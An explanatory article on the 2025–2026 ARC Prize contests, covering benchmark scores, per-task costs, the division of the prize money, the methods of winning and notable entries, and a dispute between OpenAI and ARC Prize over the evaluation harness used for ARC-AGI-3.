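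In May 2025, no commercial model had scored above 3% on the semi-private set, and the organisers regarded anything below 5% as noise. By December, the scores on that set were very different:

| System | Score, semi-private set | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, on Kaggle | 27.64% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 |

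Poetiq, a startup, wrote a harness that has the model propose a solution, check it and improve it in repeated rounds. This added 23 points to Gemini's score at 38 times the cost. Poetiq reported a similar score with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 a task, but ARC Prize had verified only the Gemini version.

NVARC ran offline on four modest processors, yet came within four points of Gemini 3 Pro at a quarter of the cost. The costs are not quite comparable, because the commercial figures are prices that companies charge, while the Kaggle figure is an estimate of what the machines are worth. NVARC's 27.64% is also a live score, which the team could improve by resubmitting.

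Both commercial models cost less than the $2.50 a task named in the grand prize rule, though closed models could not enter and neither scored near 85%. But in late 2025, a contest that enforced only the $2.50 figure would have allowed much more computation than Kaggle provided.

ARC Prize suspected that familiarity with the puzzles had raised the scores of commercial systems. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer than the standard version, referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The organisers concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, though they could not tell whether Google had included it deliberately or how much it had helped.

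NVARC had trained openly on large numbers of ARC-style puzzles, as the rules allowed, so the organisers' worry about the commercial models applies to their own winner too. ARC Prize argued in its 2025 technical report that reaching 85% was now mainly an engineering problem, but that doing so efficiently still required new scientific ideas. But if efficiency means the cost of a Kaggle run, NVARC had already shown that engineering could reduce it, by moving the compute-heavy work to a stage that nobody measured.

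## 2026: the 85% mark is passed and another grand prize stays open

The third contest ran from 25 March to 2 November 2026, and papers were due six days later. ARC Prize offered $2 million: $700,000 for ARC-AGI-2, $450,000 for papers and $850,000 for ARC-AGI-3, a new benchmark of small interactive games. In the results of 4 December, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize for a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

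The contest also grew. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 98,208 entries across the two Kaggle competitions, more than six times the 2025 figure, and 708 papers, up from 90 in 2025. The rules on internet access, licences and publication before the private scores stayed the same.

### A grand prize for the best write-up

In 2024 and 2025, the grand prize was for reaching 85%. In 2026, each of the two benchmarks had its own grand prize, and neither was for reaching 85%.

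The ARC-AGI-2 terms also changed around the launch. A version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page from 19 March, six days before the start, promised the largest award to the top score, however low, because the organisers did not plan to use ARC-AGI-2 on Kaggle again. By June, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page had a different division of the same $700,000:

| Award | March version | June version |
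|---|---|---|
| Best scores | $500,000 for five places, with $425,000 for first | $275,000 for eight places, with $75,000 for first |
| Best write-up, now called the grand prize | none | $275,000 |
| First eligible solution to score at least 85% | $200,000 | $150,000 |

The judges marked each write-up from 0 to 5 on six equally weighted criteria, and teams had seven days after the deadline to attach their code and other materials. This seems a sensible change for a benchmark in its last year. Once the organisers retire the tasks, a high score on them will be of little use, but other people can still use a well-explained method.

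Under the June terms, a score of 85% earned the bonus and the grand prize was for the write-up, but the name "grand prize" caused confusion. Faisal writes that scoring above 85% unlocked the grand prize, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) links Chen's grand prize to his score.

### What Chen and the other winners received

Faisal reports that Chen received a total of roughly $450,000 but does not break the sum down. The June terms account for most of it. The best ARC-AGI-2 score paid $75,000, and an equal quarter of the bonus would be $37,500. Chen also came second on ARC-AGI-3, for which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* page lists $15,000. These and the $275,000 grand prize add up to $402,500, so about $47,500 probably came from the paper track.

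The figures are hard to reconcile unless Chen won the grand prize. Otherwise, more than $300,000 would have had to come from papers. Faisal puts the total awards at nearly $1 million, and awards outside the paper track came to $850,000, excluding the unclaimed $700,000. That leaves less than $150,000 for papers.

ARC Prize had promised the bonus to the "first eligible solution" at 85%, but Faisal reports that all four teams shared it. Whichever team had a claim to be first therefore received about a quarter of what it might have expected. The organisers may have found "first" hard to apply because they release the private scores only after the contest. The general rules also let them issue more or fewer awards than announced.

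The paper track seems to have paid out much less than the $450,000 advertised. Before the launch, ARC Prize guaranteed $75,000 to the best three papers on its *Paper Prize* page, and set aside a discretionary pool of $375,000 for papers that scored above 4.5 out of 5. If the total was just under $1 million and these terms still applied, no more than about $75,000 of that pool was paid. First place went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, who gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code.

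### From 24% to 91% on the same hardware

Chen had the same computing limits as NVARC, the 2025 winner. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes the ARC-AGI-2 limits, which were again 12 hours on four L4 processors for 240 hidden tasks. At ARC Prize's valuation of a run, that is still about 21 cents a task. The improvement therefore came from better models and methods, or from more work before the upload, which the rules still did not limit.

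Faisal says all the winning solutions are open source and run offline. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes describes Chen's method, gives the cost of preparing it or names a base model. The 21 cents is therefore an upper limit on the cost of the final run only, but the method as a whole may have been expensive.

Nguyen and Trinh's own entries reached 56.67% on the semi-private set, which shows how much more the same hardware could do by 2026. They ran reasoning models during the 12 hours, whereas NVARC had used them only beforehand.

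Their first reasoning model, Qwen3.8-27B, has 27 billion parameters and generated about 490 tokens a second on the four processors, or 21 million in 12 hours. With roughly 340 test grids, that left 62,000 tokens per grid, enough for one long attempt at each but not two. The program therefore started a long first attempt at every grid before beginning any second attempts. It also had the model write a short Python script after each answer and tested the script on the example pairs. Scripts that passed usually gave a reliable second answer.

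These changes, with some further training on the model's own correct solutions, raised the score from 26.81% to 44.03%. ARC Prize had measured 42.36% for the original model without a time limit. Good scheduling and checking could make up for the tight Kaggle limit.

Nguyen and Trinh's best score, 56.67%, came from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a larger model that barely fit in the processors' memory. It has 125 billion parameters but uses only six billion for each token, because each layer contains 512 small networks, called experts, and sends each token to just a few of them. The model runs quickly, but all the experts take up memory, which leaves little room to work on several puzzles at once. Nguyen and Trinh removed the less useful experts, leaving 296 in each layer. Together with other memory savings, this gave the model 3.6 times as much room for its working text. A tool that let the model check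 its programs also helped it reach this score.

Training on more puzzles helped much less. Nguyen and Trinh trained NVARC's small model further on 1,920 real tasks and made better use of the processors, which raised its average from 28.96% to 33.06%. Adding up to 95,993 newly generated tasks brought no further gain. This test covered only one generator and one model, which had already been trained on millions of synthetic examples, but it suggests that the winning approach of 2025 was close to its limit. Chen's final score was about 35 points above Nguyen and Trinh's best, although the two scores come from different hidden sets.

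### What AlexNot could add in five minutes

AlexNot, at the other extreme, contains no neural network. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. The program searches for short, human-readable rules that reproduce the example grids. It keeps a population of candidate rules, alters them and retains the better ones. It uses hand-written detectors for simple patterns to guide which changes it tries.

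AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at an estimated cost of $0.000035 per task. Its score is slightly higher than the 12.64% that earned third place in 2025, though on different tasks, and its estimated cost per task is over 5,000 times lower than that of NVARC's run. This is a surprisingly good result for symbolic search, because the puzzles were chosen to resist brute force.

On Kaggle's machines, AlexNot processed all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes, leaving almost all of the 12 hours unused. Case and Danger used the remaining time to run NVARC's program, and the combination scored 31.53% on the live leaderboard. AlexNot's estimated contribution depends on which NVARC score is used as the baseline. NVARC's 2025 live score was 27.64%, but its released model later reached 29.72%, and Nguyen and Trinh got an average of 28.96% from it. A gain of two to four points is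 plausible, but repeated runs of NVARC's model typically vary by about two points, so one combined score isn't enough to determine AlexNot's contribution.

Even so, five minutes is very little time to spend for a few extra points, and a search program can solve puzzles that a neural network misses. But such a program was no longer enough to compete for the main prizes. Faisal also mentions a neural network of only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the live leaderboard, more than the 2025 winner scored with a four-billion-parameter model.

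### How far behind were the open systems?

Commercial systems probably reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2 before the Kaggle programs did, but by less than nine months. Land (2026), who built the system with the best verified score as of 3 February 2026, reports in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* that it scored 72.9% at $38.99 a task. Any verified score above 85% therefore came after that date. The Kaggle programs that passed the mark were finished by 2 November, and their scores became public a month later.

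The lower limit is less certain. *Think Through a Bottleneck*, a paper from July 2026, lists several systems that used commercial models over the internet. Symbolica's had reached 85.28% at $6.94 a task and Imbue's 95.1% at $8.71, while Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had just missed the 85% mark with 84.6% at $13.62. According to the paper, the comparison uses the public tasks, which the models may have seen in training. If Symbolica's and Imbue's scores would be as high on hidden tasks, commercial systems were at least three months ahead.

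Either way, the delay was shorter than the year or more that a reader of Greenblatt's post had predicted in 2024. The cost also fell. Symbolica's and Imbue's systems cost over 30 times the 21 cents per task that a Kaggle run allowed, though commercial prices include a profit margin and the Kaggle figure does not. ARC Prize now had four of the open-source solutions it had been waiting for since 2024, by its own measure of efficiency.

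### The games and the perfect score

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with turn-based games on a 64×64 grid. The player gets no instructions and must discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. *Schema* (2026) describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones, and a scoring method that rewards efficiency as well as success.

For each completed level, the organisers divide the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the program used, and square the result. A program that needs twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit. One that needs fewer can earn up to 1.15 times the normal credit, which can make up for a level where it used too many. Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. The score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game of five levels, a program that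 finishes only the first four can get at most 10/15, or 67%, however few actions it uses.

A score of 100% therefore requires a program to finish every level of every game and to be about as efficient as the human baseline in each game. This is much stricter than the old 85% mark, because one unfinished level would lose the $700,000. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

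Kaggle allowed nine hours on one RTX PRO 6000, a newer processor that ARC Prize reserved for this track. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes an entry that played the 110 hidden games one at a time, with about 280 seconds for each. The entry learned to predict the effects of its actions and scored only 0.20 on the live leaderboard. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports 16.53 for an agent built around a more elaborate way of perceiving the grid. Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%.

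### Paying teams to publish early

Teams could not learn from rivals' code released after entries closed, so the organisers of ARC-AGI-3 set aside $75,000 to reward publication during the contest. At the end of both June and September, the top three teams that had open-sourced their programs by the deadline received $25,000, $10,000 and $2,500.

These were large sums compared with the $40,000 for first place in the final ranking, since a team that won both milestones would earn $50,000. Publishing early was riskier for a team with a real chance of winning the $700,000, because a rival could use its code to reach 100% first.

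Tufa Labs won the first milestone with a program called The Duck. According to ARC Prize, the program ran Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, which played by writing and running Python. The model could examine each position as a picture or as text, and the program dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. Tufa Labs found that the model played worse with hand-made tools. The second- and third-place teams, Reki and Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, both started from a template ARC Prize had published and replaced its model with Gemma-4-31B.

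Other entrants used the published work. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, for example, compares its agent mainly with The Duck, on the same hardware. Tufa Labs still won in November, even though it had revealed its June program.

### GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a test outside the contest. It could not win the prize because it runs only on OpenAI's servers and is not open source, much the same reasons that ruled out o3 in 2024. These reasons would apply whatever harness ARC Prize used.

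The harness also matters in a separate dispute over how ARC Prize should test commercial models. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest parts. OpenAI said its own products keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of discarding it, a step it calls compaction. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

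ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup, without company-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet then made a partial concession. He would accept general settings available to every customer, but not a harness made for the benchmark. Different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", which he could tolerate if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly.

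By September ARC Prize was publishing two scores, one with the standard harness and one with a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The GPT-6 Astra figures below are the model's best at any reasoning setting and come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The figures for the other two models come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
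|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI was right that the standard harness gives a poor idea of what its customers can get. GPT-6 Astra's run also cost more with the harness, at $26,000 compared with $19,000 with the adapter. But the standard score measures how well a model plays when it has to rely on notes that it chose to keep. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that measure with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

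Chollet's limit on custom harnesses also has a practical reason. If ARC Prize accepted any harness, its ranking of models would largely be a ranking of the software around them. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with software that had it build and test a working model of each game. That is more than six times its score with the standard harness.

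This dispute does not arise on Kaggle, because building the harness is part of the contest. Teams choose how much of their model's reasoning to keep, up to what fits in memory. The Duck won the June milestone while dropping its oldest messages, one of the two practices OpenAI had complained about. The $700,000 grand prize carries over to the next contest for any program that can score 100% offline.
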